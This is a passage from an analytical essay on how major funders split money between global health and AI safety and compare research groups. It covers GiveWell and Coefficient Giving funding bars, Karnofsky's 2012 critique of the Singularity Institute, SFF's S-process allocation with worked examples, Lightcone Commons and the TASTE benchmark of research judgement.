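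But the conversion depends heavily on judgement. When researchers from both organisations scored the same Coefficient Giving grants in 2025, Coefficient Giving's scores were about three times as high as GiveWell's, apparently mainly because GiveWell is more sceptical about policy and research grants. Coefficient Giving gave the two sets of scores equal weight and made another adjustment for how it values health, which together raised its estimate of the value of GiveWell's grants by 44%. Under the old conversion, GiveWell's 6x would be only about 930x, slightly below the new bar, and the argument for moving money to GiveWell would no longer hold.

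GiveWell expects its grants to rise from $418 million in 2025 to about $1 billion in 2026. It attributes only about $90 million of this year's grants to the lower threshold. Its research staff has also grown from 38 to 79 in two years, and foreign aid cuts have left new funding gaps.

AI was a secondary reason, since it could reduce the need for aid later. Berger and Otis Reid, who runs the health and wellbeing work, disagree about when that might happen. They also disagree about diversification. Berger thinks it justifies giving modestly more to GiveWell's safer grants, while Reid thinks the comparison of bars already accounts for the benefit.

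### The growth in AI safety and biosecurity

Coefficient Giving has increased its spending on catastrophic risks even faster than its giving as a whole.

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168M | $351M | On track for over $1B |
| Biosecurity | $30M | $65M | Over $150M by September |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its staff now expect transformative AI sooner, partly because coding agents are improving rapidly and AI companies' revenue is growing rapidly. They also want to prepare the field for new donors, and they are finding more projects they like. The growth was hard to predict even a few months ahead. In a March letter, the chief executive warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations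 that could use more money later.

Other funders of AI safety are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million in 2025 and may direct several times that in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has also started making grants.

### Whether anything equalises AI and health

Open Philanthropy's *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios* explains that staff judge a health grant by the health or wellbeing it adds, and a catastrophic-risk grant by how much it reduces the chance of an event that endangers billions of people. Berger writes that the organisation tries to equalise marginal returns within cause areas and "sometimes across" them, but it has not published how much reduction in AI risk it counts as equal to a year of healthy life.

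The health bar can be converted into a bar for AI grants. At $100 per healthy year of life, $1 billion buys 10 million healthy years. If an AI catastrophe killed 8 billion people with 40 healthy years left each, it would destroy 320 billion healthy years, not counting future generations. To do as much good as the least cost-effective health grants that still get funded, $1 billion of AI work would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.003 percentage points. Under the earlier 2,000x bar, it would have had to lower it by about 0.006 points. If Coefficient Giving did hold health and AI grants to the same standard, halving the health bar would have been a reason to accept less cost-effective AI grants too.

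Coefficient Giving compares how the value of each cause is changing. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) gives the example of FTX. He and his colleagues had expected its Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars to work on catastrophic risks, and FTX's collapse cut their estimate of future funding for that work by more than half. They usually assume logarithmic returns, so the next dollar spent on it should do more than twice as much good as before. Together with the fall in Good Ventures' assets and rapid progress in AI, this led staff to favour moving more of the budget towards catastrophic risks.

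That reasoning doesn't require an exchange rate between health and extinction. It can show which way to move money after something changes, but not whether the original 70:30 split was close to right. It is also a reason for caution now, because if the whole field's spending had grown as fast as Coefficient Giving's, about sixfold since 2024, the next dollar would do a sixth as much good unless the problem had become more urgent or the projects had improved. Coefficient Giving believes both have happened but doesn't say by how much.

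Money may not be the main limit on AI grants this year, since Coefficient Giving says it is limited mostly by staff time. An extra dollar does little for AI safety if nobody has time to find a good use for it, although the funder could save the dollar and hire more people to spend it later.

### If one worldview is far better

One objection to diversification is that it leaves a great deal of good undone if one worldview is far better than the rest. Coefficient Giving replies that no worldview is far better in any neutral sense if they can't be compared on a common scale, and that even if they can, diminishing returns may favour a split.

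The second reply works only if no worldview is far ahead, but Karnofsky's comparison of hens and people suggests that one often will be. The first reply makes any particular split as hard to justify as it is to criticise. Even someone who finds two worldviews equally credible needs a further reason to give them equal budgets. If the reason is that each worldview deserves an equal share, the size of that share depends on how many worldviews the funder lists. Listing four instead of three cuts each share from 33% to 25%, even if nobody's beliefs have changed.

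Still, the loss from being wrong may be tolerable. Karnofsky's guess about returns implies that half the money does about 81% as much good as all of it. A funder that gives half its budget to the only cause that turns out to matter therefore loses about a fifth of what it could have achieved. If returns didn't diminish, it would lose half. His guess is from 2016, when few organisations worked on AI risk. Coefficient Giving now finds uses for a billion dollars a year, so returns may diminish more slowly than he thought, in which case a funder that diversifies would lose more.

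### How the worldviews are drawn

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell likes worldview diversification but thinks the usual list of worldviews is wrong. In *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking*, he objects to having a bucket only for helping people in the near term. He argues that someone who cares about near-term suffering has no good reason to ignore animals, and might have to put the interests of a large enough number of shrimp ahead of those of poor people. If the real motive for the bucket is to stay close to common sense, he thinks "near-term" is the wrong name.

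He would replace the three buckets with reducing suffering, reliably increasing what humanity can do, and long shots with very high stakes. Health charities would belong in the second, because healthy children grow up to work, invent things and help others. These charities would no longer compete directly with animal welfare for money, but care for the dying would, because it relieves suffering without adding much to what humanity can do.

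A commenter replied that this would change health spending far more than Chappell admits. A funder that wanted to increase human capacity might choose people by how much they could contribute, which could rule out many of the poorest. It might also spend more on education, and try to raise birth rates as well as saving infants. Chappell answered that saving lives is so much cheaper in poor countries that those countries would probably still come first. Another commenter said that most people fund health charities because they think saving a life is good in itself, and none of Chappell's buckets covers that reason.

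Chappell is right that the human-only bucket needs a better defence, but his alternative gives health charities a purpose that many of their donors don't share. The 2025 list partly answers his objection, because it no longer defines the health worldview by its exclusion of animals and instead describes it by its preference for evidence and measurable results.

### Criticism of the health surge

One critic on the EA Forum called the $1 billion for GiveWell a mistake, arguing that causes such as AI, biosecurity and American democracy offer much higher returns over ten years. Others replied that Coefficient Giving was raising its budgets in every area, so the gift took little from those causes. That reply is reasonable for 2026, especially if staff time, rather than money, limits AI grants. It is less convincing for later years, because Good Ventures could have kept the money for AI safety.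 Whether the reply holds for those years depends on whether the expected wave of new donors arrives.

*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* praises the grant but raises the concern that two of the biggest funders in effective altruism now depend on the same volatile source of wealth. It advises people who give millions to build up other organisations, and says those who give thousands can carry on as before. Its author runs a fund that might benefit from this advice.

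In *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, the head of Fortify Health, a GiveWell grantee, predicts that a funder in a hurry will favour large international charities and neglect small ones that try new things. Careful evaluation might suffer too, since it can take up to a year to find out whether fortified flour has reduced anaemia. If so, the last grants could do less good than their scores suggest, and the real bar would be below 1,000x.

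A GiveWell employee, giving a personal view, pointed out that earlier this year many people thought GiveWell could use only $500 million to $600 million, and that its planned spending then roughly doubled. But planning to spend more doesn't guarantee that GiveWell can spend it well, and another commenter noted that it granted less than it received in 2021, 2022 and 2023.

### The donors' own preferences

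Tuna and Moskovitz make the final decisions about the money from Good Ventures. Under the 2018 plan, staff would each write down their preferred split and discuss their differences before the donors decided. Berger wrote in 2024 that his organisation recommends grants but doesn't control the couple's fortune. He added that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's views.

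The 2026 budget reflects Good Ventures' long-standing wish to spend faster than its advisers recommended. Coefficient Giving says it now defers more to that wish because it expects more money from elsewhere. In December 2025 it expected GiveWell's recommendations to receive a little over 10% of its 2026 giving, close to the old figure for straightforward charity.

Staff members' views also matter. Berger spent most of his career at Coefficient Giving working on health and wellbeing, and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He now thinks AI will most likely keep progressing rapidly. Other donors can ignore the split and choose a single fund, which Coefficient Giving thinks can make sense for people who give less or are confident in one worldview.

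## How research organisations are compared

After a funder has decided how much to spend on AI-risk research, someone has to choose which groups get the money. This is harder than choosing between two malaria clinics, because an auditor can count the thousands of patients each clinic treats a year. A research group may publish nothing of lasting use for a decade and then produce one idea that changes the field, or it may never produce one.

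Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer and later one of the main donors to this research, discussed the problem with Karnofsky in an exchange published by GiveWell (2011). Tallinn hoped researchers would develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms to shut down an AGI that behaved unexpectedly. He granted that their value was hard to estimate because nobody knew when anyone would need them, and Karnofsky replied that this uncertainty was exactly his concern.

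A donor can learn little about a group's quality from its record if successes are rare. Suppose a good group has a 10% chance each year of a major result and a poor one has a 1% chance. A donor who starts out thinking a group is equally likely to be good or poor, and then sees five years without a major result, should still think there is a 38% chance that it is good.

Those rare successes may also account for most of the value. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) defends its programme, which lets chosen individuals give away other people's money, by pointing to its successes. In August 2023, four of these individuals gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with another group and won a $160 million grant, Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety. The four evidently spotted something early, but the later grant shows only that another funder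 agreed with them, and Manifund picked the example because it went well.

Research can also do harm, for instance by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner or by making them overconfident. Donors also can't judge what their next dollar would add from a group's excellent record alone, since a famous group may already have all the money it can use.

### The Singularity Institute in 2012

The Singularity Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on how to give a superintelligence good goals, was an early test case for such comparisons. Karnofsky wrote in a 2010 blog post for GiveWell that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the institute wasn't a strong opportunity for donors. He explained why at length in 2012.

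The institute expected an AGI to pursue a utility function, a measure of how good each outcome is, and to be far too powerful for anyone to stop. It believed the AGI would in effect wipe people out unless that function was "Friendly", meaning reasonably consistent with what humans want. It therefore thought someone had to work out a theory of Friendliness before anyone built an AGI.

One of Karnofsky's three main objections was that an AGI with a supposedly Friendly function would still be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the most qualified people in the world had checked the argument for its safety. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

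Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected a safer design, which he called a tool. A tool works out the best plan and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, whereas an agent carries out the plan itself. He expected that an AGI could run as a tool too, and that people could then use it to help solve the safety problem.

Finally, he gave more than a 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant. He thought less general AI might first change the world so much that early theory became useless, and he compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He concluded that the research would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would be to increase the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

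Karnofsky's criticisms of the institute itself were more ordinary. He said it had few impressive endorsements, published little and avoided setting itself goals that outsiders could check. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He gave the staff's competence a lot of weight because the institute wasn't repeating something that had worked elsewhere.

Supporters often told him that the stakes justified a donation even if the institute had only a tiny chance of success. He rejected this reasoning and pointed out that the institute's leading figures did too. He also rejected the argument that donors should support a group because nobody else worked on the problem. He argued that they could put the money in a fund reserved for existential risk and wait for a better option, which would also give the institute a reason to improve.

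Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. In comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser described recent reforms, including consolidating the bank accounts and having several people check them. Yudkowsky said these improvements could not have happened without more funding. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, listing changes that had cost very little. Yudkowsky then explained that donations had kept the institute going until it found someone able to run it.

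Yudkowsky replied that calling a system a tool doesn't make a safe one much easier to design. A systems administrator in the same discussion said that administrators routinely write a program that answers a question, then let it act without their approval once they trust it.

In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Karnofsky kept questioning it, and in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) he pressed its leaders on who was doing what. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the risk itself. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* explains that he had once guessed that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying, perhaps including the tool distinction, but stopped believing this as he got to know the field. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that year despite strong reservations about its research. It gave $3.75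 million in 2017, partly because an outside machine-learning researcher had reviewed one of MIRI's results very favourably.

Karnofsky's 2012 forecasts have a mixed record. AI companies did build agents, much as the administrator's comment suggested. But developers shape today's models by training them on examples and feedback, not by writing down a utility function and proving it safe, so his doubts about Friendliness theory seem to have held up better. The institute saw the importance of the problem years before most people, but its research may still have been a poor use of donations. A donor convinced by a group's cause still has to judge the group's work separately.

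### The Larks reviews

Karnofsky examined one organisation in depth. Every year from 2016 to 2021, Larks, a writer on the EA Forum, published a review that compared the groups producing AI safety research and tried to cover the whole field. Larks said the job was like GiveWell's, and like that of an analyst who advises investors on shares.

The 2021 review covered work from December 2020 to November 2021. Larks summarised papers, often with a sentence or two on whether the argument succeeded, then compared each group's output with its budget. Larks judged how urgently a group needed money by comparing its savings with its yearly costs. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, had about $3.5 million, enough for two or three years, and wasn't actively seeking donations. The Future of Humanity Institute had impressed Larks in earlier years, but its university had temporarily banned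 it from fundraising and it couldn't share its finances, so outsiders couldn't compare its output with its costs.

Comparing organisations by reading their papers favours some groups over others. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley published so much that Larks could cover only a sample, while a group with a single report would have had all its work read. Larks filed joint papers under the first author's organisation, so the order of names affected which organisation got credit.

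Output divided by budget is also an average, which can be much higher than the output from the next dollar. Checking a group's savings would reveal this difference only if the group were likely to leave the extra money unspent.

In one review, Larks admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and described the final comparison as subjective. Larks considered MIRI a long shot that depended on a particular view of the future, but close to irreplaceable if that view was right. The review also praised the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute for producing so much on a very small budget, but a ratio of papers to dollars could not settle which of these strengths should count for more.

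A later survey, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, sets out who is working on what but doesn't mainly aim to direct donations.

### Drawing a curve for each applicant

Tallinn's answer was to pay several people to judge the groups and to require them to estimate, in numbers, the value of giving each group another dollar. He does this through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which uses a procedure called the S-process. The S stands for "simulation" because participants can simulate many ways of dividing the money before they settle on one (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025).

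Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. In the 2021 round, recommenders defined each curve with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between. An extra "hold" entry let them value keeping money for a later round. Like Rethink Priorities' model, the software then hands out the money in small steps, each time to the applicant for whom the next dollar would do the most good.

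Suppose a recommender has $2 million and two applicants. After group A has received x million dollars, further money there does 10 − 5x units of good per million. After group B has received y million, further money there does 6 − 2y. The first $800,000 all goes to A, which brings its value down to B's starting value of 6. From then on the money goes to both groups, so that their values stay equal:

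10 − 5x = 6 − 2y, with x + y = 2

The solution is x = 8/7 and y = 6/7, so group A gets about $1.14 million and group B about $0.86 million. At that split, extra funding adds value at a rate of about 4.3 per million dollars in either group. This is the equal-margins condition, with one person's judgement used in place of the unknown curves.

| Recommender's budget | Group A gets | Group B gets | Value per million of the next dollar |
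|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8M | $0.80M | $0 | 6.0 |
| $2M | $1.14M | $0.86M | 4.3 |
| $3M | $1.43M | $1.57M | 2.9 |

The first dollar should go to group A, but most of the third million should go to B, because the value of extra money falls faster at A. A simple ranking of the two groups would not show this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also used the curves to tell other donors where more money should go after its own budget ran out, in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

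An applicant can gain by asking for more. Suppose a recommender values a group's first dollar at 10, assumes the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at the largest sum the group says it could use, and stops funding when the value reaches 5. A group that says it could use $100,000 gets $50,000. If it makes a credible case that it could use $1 million, it gets $500,000. A careful recommender can correct for this, but one in the 2021 round thought the panel had done so only partly.

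### Several recommenders and one funder

In a committee that averages its members' scores, an unusual project needs broad support. Suppose three recommenders have $1 million each. One values the first dollar to an unusual new project at 10 and the other two value it at 0, while all three value the first dollar to a conventional project at 4. The unusual project averages 3.3, so the committee would choose the conventional one. In the S-process, the recommender who values the unusual project at 10 can fund it from their own $1 million.

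Letting a single recommender fund a project is attractive in a field where a few surprising successes may matter most. It is dangerous if the project could do harm, because one recommender's mistake is enough to fund it. If ten recommenders each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will. Discussion should reduce that chance, and recommenders spend much of their meetings on the applicants they disagree about most.

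In 2025 SFF added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated panel member that uses the average of everyone's curves. The sums below show how differently it treated some applicants. The Freedom and Fairness Tracks were specialised panels of three people, and the Main Track had six.

| Applicant | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
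| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

Thirteen years after Karnofsky's assessment, MIRI still depended on a few people who thought very highly of it. Most of the money it was offered was a pledge to match other donations, so it also had to persuade more donors. FAR AI, another AI safety research group, got most of its money from the recommenders' average. The recommenders also considered SecureDNA, which works on biosecurity, so they were comparing causes as well as groups.

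Tallinn, the funder, also has a curve for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct another dollar. This gives him a lot of control without having to read every application, and he could also adjust the final amounts himself. SFF had expected each track to direct $2 million to $4 million. Freedom Track recommenders directed $14 million, and Fairness Track recommenders directed $1.8 million. Per person, the Freedom Track directed nearly eight times as much as the Fairness Track.

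The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.3 million in its 2025 round, including nearly $10 million in matching pledges. It had forecast $10 million to $20 million. For 2026, SFF expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million and planned to announce recommendations through the autumn. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* adds separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

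### Sharing the bill

Two donors who like the same project may each wait for the other to pay. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) announced a platform that extends the S-process to many funders and makes them split the cost of projects they both want to fund in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder with $9 million wants a project to get $100,000, and a funder with $1 million wants it to get $150,000. They split the first $100,000 nine to one, and the smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000, so the larger funder pays $90,000 in total and the smaller one $60,000.

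Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Commons, expected its first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Lightcone Commons has since decided that round's grants. Habryka aims to run a new round every three months, whereas SFF's main round is annual.

Funders can follow one evaluator, divide their money among several, or choose projects themselves. Habryka suggests allowing about 10 hours to choose among unfamiliar evaluators and 50 hours to choose projects directly. He wants people with very different worldviews to be able to use the same platform, but nobody can block anyone else's grant, so a funder who is wrongly enthusiastic about a project can still fund it.

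### How well people judge research in advance

All these procedures assume that informed people can tell which research is worth funding before anyone does it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE*, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experts had labelled. They estimated that humans would match the experts' labels 77% of the time, while the best AI model they tested did so 60% of the time.

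Random guessing would match 50% of the time. People get a little over half of the way from there to perfect agreement, and the best model gets a fifth of the way. The model's result is uncertain, because random guessing would do as well on 92 pairs about 4% of the time. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports that when Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

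A score of 77% is reassuring for a funder choosing between two typical proposals. It is less reassuring if most of the value lies in a few exceptional ones, because the test counts every pair equally and a judge could be right about most pairs but still miss those few. A judge who agrees with experts could also be wrong about what the research would achieve, since even well-informed experts disagree, as MIRI's reviewers did in 2016 and 2017.

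Lack of time also limits these comparisons. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes his fourth round as an SFF recommender, when the panel had more than 200 applications even after an initial filter. SFF asks recommenders for about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz has always spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time. He found AI tools a real help in handling the applications, which is consistent with TASTE if people use the models to organise information and do the ranking themselves.

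In *SFF is very suboptimal*, another recommender from that round complains that the process is slow and unpleasant for everyone involved, but guesses that its decisions still capture more than half of the value that a better system could get from the same budget. Nobody has measured this, but if the figure were near half, improving the process would do about as much good as doubling the budget.

A funder's quick and slow judgements of an applicant sometimes differ too. SFF pays some applicants in advance through "speculation grants". In 2025 the Center for AI Safety had already received about $434,000 this way when SFF finished its full process and recommended only $289,000.

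### Conflicts of interest

Most people who know enough to judge AI safety groups work at one, used to work at one, or have friends who do. In a 2021 review, Larks told readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation covered, because Larks had many conflicts and wasn't free to disclose them all.

SFF handles conflicts of interest with rules. In 2021, recommenders declared their conflicts and the panel voted on them. A recommender with a conflict involving a group could answer questions about it but couldn't otherwise join the discussion or give it money. Excluding one recommender hurts an applicant less than it would in a committee, since any other recommender can still fund it. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, sat on the Main Track in 2025, but nearly all of MIRI's money came from the Freedom Track.

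Even with such rules, a recommender may hesitate to criticise a group whose leader could judge the recommender's own application next year. SFF's 2025 round recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which now runs Lightcone Commons. Habryka, Lightcone Infrastructure's chief executive, is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons.

Fees also give evaluators an incentive to recommend spending. Evaluators on the new platform normally receive 2% of the money they direct, so one who directs $5 million earns $100,000 but would earn nothing for persuading funders to keep it. Paying evaluators for their time, whatever they advise, would avoid this but do less to attract evaluators whom funders trust.

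Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the wealth of two funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz, depends heavily on AI. If so, groups that want to restrict AI companies are asking for money from people who profit when those companies grow. Tallinn's stated priorities include legal limits on AI development, which suggests that this conflict of interest hasn't determined what he funds, but a less independent donor might avoid groups that seek such limits.

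### The shortage of grantmakers

In 2021 SFF's recommenders had trouble finding enough good projects, and any one recommender, given the whole $9.6 million to distribute, would have returned a substantial part of it. By 2026 Mowshowitz would have been happy for his choices to receive far more than the round could provide. Yet elsewhere money remains unspent because too few people are available to allocate it.

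Coefficient Giving expected each new AI grantmaker to direct over $30 million in their first year, and possibly over $100 million. It said that when it makes one fewer hire, the money that person would have directed usually goes unspent for another year. On these figures, a competent grantmaker's work could be worth much more than a large donation, but only if their grants are clearly better than what the money would otherwise fund later.

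A former SFF recommender found the shortage hard to believe. SFF brings in people for a month or two, and they give millions to groups that seem good and short of money. The recommender argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't. Coefficient Giving's staff replied that some of those groups want to depend less on its money, some of their plans fall below its funding bar, and others are waiting for review. They also wondered whether grantmakers with more time and private information would have made all of SFF's choices.

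Their stronger point was that SFF mostly chooses among people who apply, while Coefficient Giving increasingly looks for something the field lacks, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies, and then recruits a founder to build it. That takes far more staff time per dollar. Borrowed recommenders can relieve a shortage of people to assess applicants, but not a shortage of people to find these gaps and recruit founders. Coefficient Giving has hired some grantmakers straight from university, and they have directed large sums within 18 months, but it can hire only a limited number before it needs more experienced people to manage them.
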